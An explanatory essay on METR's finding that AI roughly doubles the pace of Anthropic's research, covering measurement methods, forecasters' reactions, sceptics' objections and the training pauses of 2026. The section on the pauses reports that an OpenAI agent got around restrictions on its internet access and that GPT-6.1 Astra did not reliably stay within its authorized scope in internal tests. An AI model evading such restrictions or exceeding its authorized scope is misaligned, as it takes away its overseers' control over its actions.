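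People can also give different answers depending on how they understand the question. A researcher who can make 12 graphs in the time one used to take is 12 times as fast at making graphs, but may need only two of them. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the *value* of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and METR gives reasons to think even these are too high.

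In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research proposed a precise definition of such speed-ups. AI gives a fourfold speed-up if a company would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. By that standard, Redwood thought a real fourfold gain in April was very unlikely. Such a gain would have cut the expected wait for a fully automated programmer from four years to about 1.3.

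Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it doesn't directly measure research. In July 2026 METR published a note on converting code output into research uplift, titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, and a simple calculation shows how a logarithm can arise. Suppose that coding makes up half the value of a researcher's work, and that extra code loses value in proportion to how much there already is, so that once output has doubled, the next line is worth half as much. An eightfold increase in code then adds about 2.1 times the code's original value. Since code was half of the total, this roughly doubles the value of the researcher's work. If coding was only a quarter of the total, the gain is about 50%.

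The same reasoning explains part of the gap between 12 and 2. Staff could do much of their work several times as fast and the company would still progress only about twice as fast, because it waits for experiments, gets less from each additional one, and depends on work that AI hasn't sped up. So the polls are consistent with METR's estimate but are only weak evidence for it.

### One doubling and a loop that sustains itself

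One doubling of speed does not necessarily lead to another. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30. If AI assistance has given researchers a single large boost, the models will also gain 30 points in each of the next two years. If the speedup is self-sustaining, better models will speed up research again, and the gains might rise to 60 points in the second year and 120 in the third. Both cases look the same in the first year, and measurements so far cover only about one year.

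METR thinks the speed-up may be growing, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Rodriguez writes that if the pace kept doubling, two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Her arithmetic is correct, but so far there is evidence for only the first doubling. Both the gradual start that Christiano expects and a speed-up that later levels off would include a stage like the present one.

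METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but compute kept growing at its usual rate and still contributed to the total. A software-driven explosion, strictly defined, would have to accelerate without growth in compute, and METR's public findings don't directly show whether the loop is strong enough to do so.

But the same fact implies that software improved more than twice as fast as before. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the past growth in task length to better software and 54% to more compute. If the same split applies to AECI, and compute contributes as much as before, software's contribution must have risen from 46 to 146 for the total to double from 100 to 200. Software progress would then have sped up more than threefold, at a time when most economists expected research to be getting harder. That would explain why METR's own team, according to Zvi, had not expected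 to find a substantial acceleration.

People still direct much of the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly as an assistant and seldom makes an important contribution on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. If AI helps only as an assistant, the gains could run out once researchers have delegated everything they know how to delegate. That limit would be further off if AI started to choose and complete projects.

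### How the forecasts changed

The report changed more minds among forecasters than among sceptics. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi changed his views only slightly because he had expected something like this. He thought people who were shocked should ask why they had not believed the companies earlier.

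Most of these reactions are based on one report about one company, so they aren't independent confirmation. But they show that well-informed people had made a testable prediction and accepted that it failed.

The result partly offsets an earlier miss by the AI Futures Project. Its early 2026 review of *AI 2027* found that real progress was behind the scenario. But AI research in the scenario does not reach twice its normal speed until early 2027, so Anthropic would be a few months ahead on this measure. The project had already begun to adjust to faster growth. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleague Halstead used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for task lengths.

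Naam thinks forecasts based on task length don't describe real work. In November OpenAI extended its records of how its models perform on its own research tasks, and Google DeepMind had published similar figures with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his calculation, benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

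Naam's data and METR's can both be right. A model that reliably does only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher hours a day, if the researcher gives it many of them and combines the results. The 16-minute limit is strong evidence against the claim that AI can run research unattended, but much weaker evidence against a twofold speed-up from AI assistance. It could also limit further speed-up, because a person who must hand out and check work every quarter of an hour can supervise only a limited number of agents.

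Other sceptics had already objected to the benchmarks themselves. In May Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate on software tasks is a poor measure of reliability or general intelligence, and that Mythos was not far above the trend on Epoch AI's broader index. METR shares part of this concern, since it limits its own conclusion to well-specified tasks. But benchmarks could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though in 2026 AI helped to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

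Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and asked it to publish data like OpenAI's. Such data would help resolve the conflict with METR's figures. If task lengths at Anthropic were growing much faster than at OpenAI, the speed-up would probably be real and specific to Anthropic. If they were as short as OpenAI's and growing as slowly, it would mean either that AI assistance matters more than independent AI work or that the benchmarks exaggerate the gain.

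### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work while outsiders were trying to measure its pace. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

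A pause lowers the measured pace of progress without making AI any worse at research. If work stops completely and nobody makes up for it later, losing three weeks reduces a year's progress by about 6% and three months' progress by 23%. The pauses are too short to hide a doubling in Anthropic's annual figures, but they could easily distort a comparison between the summer and the autumn. The slow growth Naam reports from June to October covers the months when OpenAI was holding back its best models, so the company's caution may explain part of it.

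Shelved models affect the public record for longer. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then didn't release it, Epoch AI's index will show no progress for months in which there was some. When the company releases that model or a successor, the index will jump, which will look like a sudden acceleration. A slowdown like the one Amodei called for on 12 September, halfway through METR's study, would make this worse. Researchers would then need to know when companies finished their models. METR had those dates for Anthropic, but the public usually doesn't have them.

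OpenAI's September pause might also provide evidence that surveys cannot provide, because its researchers temporarily worked without tool use by their most capable models. The company could estimate how much of its speed comes from AI by comparing how many experiments they finished, and how much those experiments improved its methods, in the weeks before and during the pause. The comparison would probably exaggerate AI's contribution, because some people also left research during the pause to work on security.
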